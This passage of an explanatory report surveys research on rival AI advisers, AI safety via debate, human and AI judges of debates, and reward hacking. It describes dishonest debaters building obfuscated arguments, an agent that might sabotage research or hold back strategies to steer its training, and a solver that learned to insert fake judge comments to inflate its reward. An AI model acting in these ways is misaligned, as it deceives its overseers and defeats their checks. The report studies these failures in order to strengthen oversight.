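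The result compares sets because there are often many equilibria (situations in which no sender gains by changing only his own plan). With two or more senders, full revelation is always an equilibrium, even if every sender dislikes it, because one sender's silence changes nothing when the others reveal everything. A cautious decider should not count on that equilibrium and should consider the least informative one instead. The two lawyers have exactly opposed aims, and for them full revelation is the only equilibrium.

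Gentzkow and Kamenica let each sender match his investigation to the others' as closely as he likes. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) instead assume that the investigations are independent, and find that most exactly opposed preferences still lead to full revelation.

### When a second adviser doesn't help

Opponents may both want to hide the same thing. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, the defendant has confessed to terrorism, and the only question is whether the CIA got the confession legally or by torture. The lawyers disagree about the verdict, but neither wants terrorist groups to learn about the CIA's methods. If this shared concern is fairly strong, the judge may end up assigning a probability of only 0.25 or 0.75 to the confession being legal, in which case a quarter of her verdicts will be wrong. The grid system and a rival AI could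 disagree about who should run the grid while both preferring that the board never learn how often AI forecasts fail.

Two advisers can even leave a decider worse off than one. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an abstract example, which might be adapted to the grid board. The board has to decide whether to close the control room and, much less importantly, which of two firms should get a repair contract. Both advisers want the board to make the right decision about the control room, but they benefit only if it also splits the contract between the firms. A single adviser would reveal the facts about the control room and say little about the firms. But if both advisers reveal which firm is better, the board will not split the contract, so neither gains by telling it about the control room. Neither can change this by withholding what they know about the firms, because the other has revealed the same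 fact.

This doesn't contradict the general result. The board has learned about the contract instead of the control room. Because these are different subjects, neither outcome counts as more informative, even though the board cares far more about one of them.

The decider's ability also matters. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies advisers who can withhold facts but can't falsify them. A sophisticated decider who knows what facts might exist, and what the adviser wants, can treat silence as bad news. Even a lone adviser then has to disclose, so competition may be unnecessary. If the decider is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition generally isn't enough unless the advisers' interests are so opposed that any fact one wants to hide, another wants to reveal. The grid board is poorly informed, and the laboratory experiments on disclosure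 suggest that people are not suspicious enough of silence, so the board would have to rely on finding advisers with opposed interests.

Li and Norman (2018), in *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders*, construct cases in which adding a sender reduces the information revealed. This can happen if senders cannot match their investigations to each other's, if they take turns, or if they choose between plans at random. Li and Norman (2019), in *Sequential Persuasion*, show that when senders take turns, adding one who moves first cannot make the outcome less informative. On this argument, the board should hear a new rival before the grid system. However, their model assumes that searching is free, so it does not account for the reason given for hearing the rival second, which was that the board could then set a bonus for the rival's search.

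### Advisers whose biases cancel out

Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Sender Persuasion* that real advisers are rarely exact opposites. Several AI developers might each want something slightly different from the user, while all want her to be reasonably satisfied. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when competition between these developers' AIs could serve a user as well as a single AI that fully shared her aims.

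Their main condition is that the AIs' biases roughly cancel. Let u(a, y) be how good action a is for the user when the true state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be how good it is for AI number i. Then for every action and every state,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

The weights w₁ to wₖ cannot be negative and must add up to 1, c is any constant, and ε is the largest mismatch allowed. The convex hull of the AIs' aims is the set of all such weighted averages. The condition therefore requires the user's aims to lie in or near this hull, but no single AI's aims have to be close to the user's.

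Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor who consults AIs made by drug companies. Each AI prefers better treatments but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own company's drug. Suppose drug A would do a patient 0.6 units of good and drug B 0.5. Company A's AI values prescribing drug A at 0.8 and drug B at 0.3, while company B's AI values them at 0.4 and 0.7. Company B's AI would choose the worse drug for this patient, and company A's would do so for some other patients. But the average of the two AIs' values is 0.6 for drug A and 0.5 for drug B, which matches the doctor's values, so ε is zero.

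The doctor doesn't have to calculate this average or even know the weights. Suppose that in some equilibrium she does worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI. Either company's AI could switch to telling her everything she needs, and in either case she would then make the best choice. Since this is an equilibrium, neither AI would gain by switching. But the doctor's payoff is the weighted average of theirs, so she wouldn't gain either, which contradicts the assumption that she was doing worse. When the biases cancel only roughly, the same argument shows that she falls short by at most 2ε.

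This proof requires that a perfectly aligned AI could teach the user exactly which action is best. Collina and colleagues also prove a version in which it could teach her only roughly how good each action is. That version requires the user to report her beliefs honestly throughout the conversation, and to choose better-looking actions with higher probability rather than always picking the best-looking one. A small change in what she learns then makes only a small change in what she does. In their last version, the user tries out all the AIs and then relies on the one that serves her best. In every equilibrium, she does as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI, to within 2ε. This result needs no assumption about how much an aligned AI could teach her.

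To test whether biases cancel in practice, Collina and colleagues used a language model with one prompt to stand in for a person judging 1,000 ethical scenarios. They made 100 imperfect copies by rewording the prompt. The best weighted combination of the copies had about 52% less error than the best single copy. When they used the same method to predict people's average film ratings, the reduction was about 75%. Simple averaging did badly, and for the films it was worse than the best single copy. In a third test, weighted combinations of nine language models' answers to opinion polls also came closer to individual people's answers than any single model's answers did.

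These results are encouraging, but the tests measured average error, and the theory requires a close match for every action in every state. An AI could match the board's aims on a thousand routine repairs and depart from them only on whether the board should be able to dismiss it. Rewordings of one prompt are also likely to miss the target in different directions, while companies that all profit when people rely on AI might miss it in the same one.

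Collina and colleagues also calculated equilibria for small games with at most six AIs. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and in most cases did significantly better with two AIs than with one.

Consulting several biased AIs gives a user this protection only if the AIs adapt to each other, as another courtroom example shows. Suppose 60 of 90 defendants are guilty, and each lawyer plans as if the other didn't exist. Without evidence, the judge would convict everyone, so the prosecutor reveals nothing. The defender proves that 30 of the guilty defendants are guilty, which leaves 30 guilty and 30 innocent. In this version the judge acquits when the odds are even, so she frees the remaining 60. A third of her verdicts are wrong, as many as if she had heard from neither lawyer, even though the average of the lawyers' aims exactly matches her own.

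It isn't clear that real AI developers would adapt in the right way. Yachbes and Tardos note that Hossain and colleagues proved that finding even one sender's best plan, with the others' plans fixed, is computationally hard in general. The board can't rely on a theorem about equilibria if the grid system and its rival never reach one.

The model also has only one user, the doctor, whereas an AI usually serves many. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users who want different things. If each AI can treat each user differently, a similar condition still protects every user. If each AI must treat all users the same way, an equilibrium can exist in which nobody learns anything useful, because an AI may hide a fact from everyone to stop some users from acting on it. A grid system that publishes one report for the board,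 investors and electricity traders could have the same motive. A stricter condition restores the guarantee, but in a test on polling data, the mismatch was about 40% larger under it.

### How well the grid board fits the models

Evidence is free in these models, but testing a power grid costs money. If evidence cost money in the courtroom, a lawyer would stop proving cases once the next one cost more than the verdicts it would change were worth to him. Full revelation would then fail. The result that more competition can't reduce information would also fail, because advisers with similar aims may each wait for the other to pay for a test. This problem affects Collina and colleagues' results less, because their AIs already have the information and only have to share it, though someone would still have to pay to gather any information the AIs lack.

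Competition can reduce how much persuaders reveal when each has access to different information. In a 2016 revision of their paper, Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two companies that each sell a drug with a 20% chance of working for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the rest buy only if a drug's chance of working is above 50%. Each company can let patients find out whether its own drug would work for them, but not whether its competitor's would. If both stay silent, each sells to 25% of patients. If both reveal, each sells to 34%. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20% and its silent competitor sells to 40%, because the patients who always buy choose the untested drug when the tested one won't work. Each company therefore sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, although the two would tell patients everything if they cooperated.

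The outcome changes if each company can also test the other's drug, because each would like to expose its competitor. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition is guaranteed not to reduce information, whatever the senders want, only if each sender can produce alone any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. A rival operator that can show the board only its own record is like a drug company that can test only its own drug. Adding more operators would help slowly. Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, find that senders who can describe only their own proposals disclose more as their number grows, but disclose everything only as that number approaches infinity.

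A decider can encourage rival persuaders to reveal more by announcing in advance how she will treat evidence. Suppose two companies bid to run the grid, each has a 30% chance of being reliable, and the board hires whichever looks better if it is at least 50% likely to be reliable. If both run honest trials, each wins about 26% of the time. A company can raise its chance to 42% against an honest competitor by designing an easier trial, which it sometimes passes even when it is unreliable. If the board had promised to hire only a company that had proved its reliability beyond doubt, a company using the easier trial would never be hired. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) shows that a suitable promise makes full revelation an equilibrium whatever the decider believes at the start. Without one, it is an equilibrium only for some starting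 beliefs. But no trial of a power grid proves anything beyond doubt, and the board would be tempted to break its promise for a company that was probably good enough.

Collina and colleagues' original guarantee also depends on the AIs having equal access to information, because any of them must be able to become the honest one. Their follow-up allows the AIs to have different information, but it guarantees the user only what she could learn from facts they all share. If only the grid system has the fault logs, the guarantee doesn't cover anything she could learn only from those logs.

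The next assumption is that the advisers' biases offset each other. This is plausible for drug companies, because a sale for one is often a lost sale for another. It is less plausible for two AI systems asked whether people still need a control room. Suppose the board values keeping the room open at 0.5 and closing it at 0.2, while both AIs value keeping it open at 0.5 and closing it at 0.7. The smallest possible ε is then 0.25, so the theorem guarantees only that the board will come within 0.5 of its best result. Closing the room would leave the board 0.3 below its best result, so the theorem does not rule out that mistake. Adding ten more AIs with the same bias would not reduce ε, but adding a single adviser who wanted the room open even more than the board did, such as a union of control-room engineers, could reduce it to zero.

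None of the guarantees is designed to hold if senders collude, because an equilibrium rules out only gains that a sender could make alone. If the lawyers in the terrorism case could coordinate, they would tell the judge nothing.

All these guarantees assume that the decider draws the right conclusions. Gentzkow and Kamenica acknowledge that no sender in their model can drown out the others with useless messages. If the grid system could hide a rival's test result among 5,000 pages of forecasts, it would in effect be removing information, and the asymmetry behind their general result would disappear. Collina and colleagues allow for a user who sometimes chooses a slightly worse action, but she must still form correct beliefs from what she hears. Their result therefore would not cover a user who makes the systematic errors that experimenters have found in people judging AI debates.

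These models also have no dominant persuader. A sender may know more than the others or have more evidence, but he can't make the same evidence more convincing by explaining it better. In the prosecutor example, one proof of guilt from the defender changes the verdict on 59 other people, because the judge notices that their probability of guilt has fallen from 50% to 49%. A board member listening to two AI systems argue about voltage stability would probably miss a change that small, and might be swayed by whichever system was easier to follow.

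## How debate between AI systems is meant to work

In AI debate, two AI systems argue under rules meant to narrow their argument to one point that the judge can check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

In one version of debate, two AI systems are given a question and each answers it. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. Developers use the verdicts from a great many debates to train both systems to win. People could not judge all of these debates, so a model that predicts human verdicts would judge most of them.

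Unlike lawyers and devil's advocates, the two systems choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a falsehood. They may both choose the same answer. A debater may also say that the question is too hard to settle, though it then has to win that argument. Irving and colleagues hope that training will lead both systems to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

### A debate about the control room

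Suppose the grid board asks whether the grid would have survived last winter's near miss without its control room. The grid system answers yes, because its automatic controls dealt with the shortage. A rival answers no, because an operator started a reserve turbine by hand at 18:42. The system replies that it had already ordered the turbine to start, so the operator made no difference. The rival replies that the order never reached the turbine. The turbine's log records every start command and its source, so a board member can settle the dispute by reading one line.

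A debate covers only a small part of what could be argued about a question. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best move depends on a vast number of possible continuations, but a single game between strong players is evidence of which move was better. Similarly, if each debater picks its best line of attack, the outcome is evidence about the lines they didn't pursue. The rules therefore punish a debater that changes its answer halfway through, and one refuted claim is enough to lose. Human judges may find this harsh, since a court would not normally reject a whole case over one wrong date.

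The last piece of evidence also has to be genuine. If the grid system could edit the turbine's log, reading it would settle nothing.

### Why lying might be harder

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the turbine example, the system had to keep its story consistent with every record of the evening, while the rival needed only one that contradicted it. Irving and colleagues say experiments must show whether this holds in any particular setting.

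Irving and colleagues support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. A judge working alone can answer only the questions she can work out herself. If an adviser gives her an answer she can check, like a completed sudoku, she can settle harder questions. If two opponents answer each other over many rounds, she can in theory settle even harder ones, such as who would win a long board game with perfect play. Computer scientists call these three classes of problem P, NP and PSPACE. Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to quick calculations can decide any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly.

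A counting dispute shows how this can work. Suppose the grid system reports that its demand forecasts were badly wrong in 40 of last year's 8,760 hours, and the rival disputes that count as too low. The system gives a separate count for each half of the year, and the rival picks the half it disputes. They repeat this with the disputed half until only a single hour is in dispute, which takes at most 14 splits. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and whether the forecast for that hour was badly wrong.

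The rival can always pick the correct half if it knows the true counts. The proof ensures that it knows them by assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (2020) describes tests with human debaters and judges, and remedies for several dishonest tactics. To stop an AI debater from exploiting vague language, for example, Barnes and Christiano proposed saving a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. Its opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. Unlike a human witness, the copy doesn't know what has happened in the debate since, so a debater that keeps changing its meaning will contradict its copy.

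They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, but neither can find the mistake. Suppose the grid system claims that no three simultaneous faults among the grid's 2,000 main components would cause a national blackout. There are about 1.3 billion combinations, and at a minute per simulation, one computer would need about 2,500 years to check them all. The rival has studied similar grids and is nearly certain that some combination would cause a blackout, but doesn't know which. Each time the system splits the list, the rival has to guess which half to dispute. After about 31 guesses, the one combination left for the judge to check will almost certainly be harmless, and the rival will lose even though it was right.

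An honest system defending a safe grid would look almost the same to the judge. In both cases, one side says a long argument is sound, the other says it probably contains a mistake, and the step they check turns out to be correct.

Such arguments are fairly easy to build. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and would have about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer were false. It argues that this claim supports its answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, it has either reached something true or built up enough false premises to defend almost anything. Barnes and Christiano could do this for every physics question they were studying.

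They concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a flaw by searching, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. Later researchers have tried both approaches.

### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater must write out its whole argument in steps that people could check given enough time. The other debater reads it all and points to a step it thinks is wrong, and people judge only that step. In one of the paper's examples, an AI reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn leaves out a study and estimates a 75% chance that a human rater would call the study flawed. If its opponent objects, raters examine that study, and the objection fails if about three-quarters of them call it flawed.

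An honest debater can provably win with not much more effort than solving the problem takes, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but the debaters must be able to predict those judgements accurately. Where people's judgements vary, the conclusion must also not be too sensitive to small shifts in them, and the number of judgements needed rises with the square of that sensitivity.

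*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem's debate query complexity as the number of bits, or single yes-or-no digits, that the judge has to read. For a calculation with a billion simple steps, the judge needs only about 33 bits. Thirty identify the step that one debater disputes, and three give that step's result and its two inputs. The paper proves that if debate can settle a type of question at all, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

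This proof assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. It also measures the judge's work in bits rather than hours, and a board member might need a day to understand one disputed step.

The larger difficulty is that some arguments are too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that reasoning short for an AI can become impossibly long when the AI has to spell it out in steps people can judge. Human experts have a similar problem when their confidence comes from years of experience.

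### Rejecting fragile arguments

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) let the debaters explore only part of the argument. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, only has to give each part a probability of being true, not find the false part. The prover then picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, its reward grows with the size of the error.

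Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If the prover then splits that part in the same way, the error falls to about one point, so the prover gains very little by hiding the flaw.

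Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it can answer every part correctly and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts cannot greatly change the conclusion. They also prove that, whether or not the argument is stable, an estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average if it has comparable computing power and adapts to the prover's strategy. Because this second guarantee covers only the average over many questions, the judge may still get some of them wrong.

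A true claim loses if the only arguments for it are fragile. The board might then keep a control room it could safely have closed, which is the less dangerous mistake. An early version of the proof had an error in the definition of stability. Three of the paper's co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and corrected it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, then replaced the probabilities with a simpler test. Suppose everyone agrees that the grid is safe if most of 99 stress tests succeeded, and the grid system claims that 66 did. If most in fact failed, at least 17 of those claims are false, so a rival that challenges one at random has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false one. But if the system claims only 50 successes, a single false claim could change the conclusion, and the rival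 might have a one-in-fifty chance of finding it. The rival can instead object that the argument is too sensitive, and the system loses immediately.

Each test result may depend on further claims. If there are three such layers and a debate has a one-in-four chance of finding the error at each, it has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false conclusion. About 190 debates would give a 95% chance of exposing it, while checking everything could take nearly a million judgements.

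Li and colleagues prove that this kind of guarantee holds for every question, whatever the dishonest side does, and that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever its opponent does. As before, an honest system must have a stable argument and be able to answer every part of it. They also prove that no protocol can work with substantially fewer judgements on the same argument if it learns about human judgement only by asking people questions. Reducing the number substantially would require a further assumption about the judges or the problem.

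All these protocols rely on people to judge the final point well. None rules out judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an isolated data centre, which the company resets after each run. The case has four premises:

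1. Training has made the agent good at debate, so that neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy. The developers need evidence that the agent has not avoided trying winning strategies in order to keep training from reinforcing them. It might, for example, never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers except in a small share of cases. This requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, mostly stable questions, and human judges without large systematic errors.
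3. The error rate stays low once the agent is at work. The company keeps holding debates about its answers and actions, and retrains it on the results.
4. The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm. If the agent takes 500 actions in a run and one in 1,000 is bad, it will average one bad action every two runs. Sabotage that needs five bad actions in the same run is then very unlikely, unless the agent can coordinate its errors or carry work over from one run to the next.

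Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. They do not know how to get the evidence the first premise needs, and they expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the second. *Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)* adds that safety cases for AI alignment differ from those in established safety-critical industries, which consider how to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

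The fourth premise fails for the grid board. Closing the last control room is a single decision that could do enormous harm, so a low average error rate is not enough.

### From training to advising a board

The method Irving and colleagues propose needs debaters of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger one might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Developers can arrange this in training by using two copies of one model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the debaters as "equally-capable" when introducing the method. But the grid system may be stronger than any rival the board can find. A copy would match its strength but might share its aims and blind spots.

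Some later protocols depend less on equal strength. In doubly-efficient debate, a weaker rival can win if it can check every step of the written argument. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the rival only has to understand how the parts support the conclusion and doesn't need to know which parts are false. Prover-estimator debate would be harder for the board to use. Its proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly consulting the prover, so an outside rival would need extensive access to the grid system.

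Most of this work is also about training. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate? (2019)* describes debate as a way to get advice safely from highly capable AI, but in the original proposal the model can answer without a debate once it is trained. Random mistakes by judges should largely average out over thousands of training debates, whereas the board could lose its control room after one wrong verdict. The grid system is already trained, so losing a hearing would not make it more honest unless its developer used the verdict to retrain it.

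The board can still adopt the rules. It could make the system commit to an answer in advance, then let the rival choose which part to attack and question saved copies of the system. If an argument for closing the control room has many parts and would fail if any one of them were false, the board could reject it. The board could even hold the 190 debates in the stress-test example, which would leave each of its nine members with about 21 final points to judge.

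## Experiments on weaker judges of AI debates

The proofs about debate assume that somebody can judge the final disputed point correctly. Researchers have tested how well people and AI systems judge debates, using questions whose answers the researchers know but the judge might not. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge may question the AI. In most experiments the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would do no better than chance.

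The early results were mixed. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about short stories. In 2023 Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and found that debate worked better than consultancy with human debaters, but not with GPT-4. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, explains that the debaters could show the judge certified quotations from the story. A lone consultant had no opponent to quote the passages that hurt the consultant's case, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many judges went wrong because the consultant had obscured the evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found gains with AI debaters who could see a story hidden from the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024)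 found further gains from training the debaters to win, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. But in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that on tasks with no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting a weaker AI judge answer alone.

### Judges who already have an opinion

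Overseers usually have a view on a question before they hear it debated. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds. Each person judged several claims, which gave 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

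Carro and colleagues chose scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. One question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only paid for exploratory research. About half the participants began with a false general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate in speeches of up to 100 words. The study had 507 participants across five arrangements, and each person judged only one question.

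| Study | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

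In the COVID-19 study, debate's 10-point lead over consultancy came mostly from people with mainstream views, who abandoned a correct answer in 23% of consultancies but only 9% of debates. Sceptics improved under both procedures, and debate's lead among them, just under 5 points, could easily be due to chance.

The gain in Carro and colleagues' study is statistically significant, but the debate group started well below 50%, so its accuracy would probably have risen somewhat even if people had guessed again. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. With such small groups, the 9-point difference in final accuracy could be chance, and 53 right answers out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. When Carro and colleagues kept only the answers given with at least 85% confidence after a debate, 75% were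 right, but this left little more than a quarter of the answers.

Both studies also used a consultant that was wrong much more often than a good delegate would be. In Rahman and colleagues' data, people reached the right answer in 84% of the consultancies where the consultant was right and 37% of those where it was wrong. If people had responded in the same way to a consultant that was right nine times in ten, they would have been right about 79% of the time, compared with 70% after debates. Debate would produce more right answers only if the consultant were right less than about 70% of the time.

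For the grid board, this is the trade-off between c, the share of bad advice it rejects, and f, the share of good advice it rejects. Going by these figures, replacing a single adviser with a debate would raise c from 37% to about 70% and f from 16% to about 30%. If the delegate is usually reliable, the board would catch more of the delegate's mistakes but make more mistakes overall.

### Voting and discussion

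The voting panels in the table did best, but their members never met. Carro and colleagues formed the panels afterwards from answers people had given individually. In the groups that did meet, 63.0% of people were right after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it, so discussion did not improve accuracy.

Majority voting helps when each voter is right more often than not. If nine board members each had a 57.6% chance of being right, and their mistakes were independent, a majority would be right about 68% of the time. At 41.3% each, the debate group's starting accuracy, a majority would be right only 29% of the time. Nine people who hear the same debate will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller.

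Discussion can make a panel of AI judges less accurate when its members share the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues gave three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different starting beliefs and let them discuss each debate. When outnumbered, a copy that was right gave up its answer 26% of the time, while a copy that was wrong switched to the right answer only 18% of the time. Making the three agree reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The models in these panels also had different invented personalities, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

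The board's nine members should therefore vote privately and record their confidence before they talk. A board that uses AI judges should take them from different developers.

### Tricks that work for either side

A debater can also win votes by presenting the same evidence differently. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems debate four detective stories, one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each story had one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a trick. The tricks were fixing an early impression in the judge's mind, using logical fallacies, adding impressive jargon and arguing at greater length. Neither side was allowed to invent facts.

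Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a small bonus by naming the culprit. On average, a trick moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. A side that would win half the time in a plain debate would win about 59% of the time with a trick. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so it is unclear which works best.

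The average trick is probably weaker than this, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that moved at least one of six AI judges the intended way and none the other way. But the debaters were told to use these tricks, and a system trained to win might find better ones. Only one side used a trick in any debate, so we don't know whether the effects would cancel out if both did.

Speaking order may matter more than any of the tricks. People named the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing him spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But each story always had the same first speaker, and there were only four stories, so some of this difference may come from the stories themselves. Across both orders, people were right only slightly more than half the time.

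The 88 judges who correctly identified which side had used a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Among judges who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Careful readers may be more likely both to focus on physical evidence and to reach the right verdict, so this doesn't prove that pointing people to physical evidence would help. But the board could easily ask each member to write down which log entry or test result decided their vote.

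### When a critic helps an AI judge

AI judges would decide most debates in training, so their accuracy matters too. Carro and colleagues tested eight models as judges without giving them any starting beliefs. Debate significantly improved accuracy only for GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger judges already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from debate and might be persuaded to abandon correct answers.

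In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when a critic helps. A stronger model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. A second copy of that model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model that saw the whole problem judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition there was no critic, but the first model still argued for its own answer, so no model was assigned a false answer to defend.

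The experiments scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last column of the table gives, for a sample of debates, the share of the judge's correct verdicts that it reached by working through the problem instead of relying on what the debaters told it.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge checked for itself |
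|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was present. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B checked for itself in 82% of its correct verdicts, but with one it mostly summarised what each side had said.

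Elasky and colleagues found this pattern in only five pairings, so they treat it as a hypothesis. The gain for the large Qwen pairing also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they add mathematics problems and conclude that debate helps once the judge is capable enough.

The successful critics raised c without raising f much. Judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about the same share of right ones. If the grid system is right nine times in ten, catching another 10% of its errors would raise the board's accuracy by one percentage point, a small improvement.

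Nearly all of this benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument changed almost no verdicts. On the programming problems, a second consultant did not provide the same benefit as a critic. One independent check may therefore help the board more than a long hearing.

### Training against a judge

Reward hacking occurs when a system in training learns to score well without doing the task well. When the score comes from a judge, the system may learn to exploit the judge's errors, which is called judge hacking and can happen even without a debate. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a model can't reliably judge whether an answer it has been shown is correct, so training on its verdicts can reward incorrect answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against AI judges learned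 to produce deceptive outputs that also scored well on a popular public test.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward. One Gemini model learned to play both a solver, which answered competition-style mathematics questions, and a critic, which attacked the answers. A smaller Gemini model, which did not change during training, judged each answer eight times. If it approved an answer six times, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

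Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held up. The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers.

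The 2-point gain is modest, but the stability is valuable because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and may keep training a system that is getting worse.

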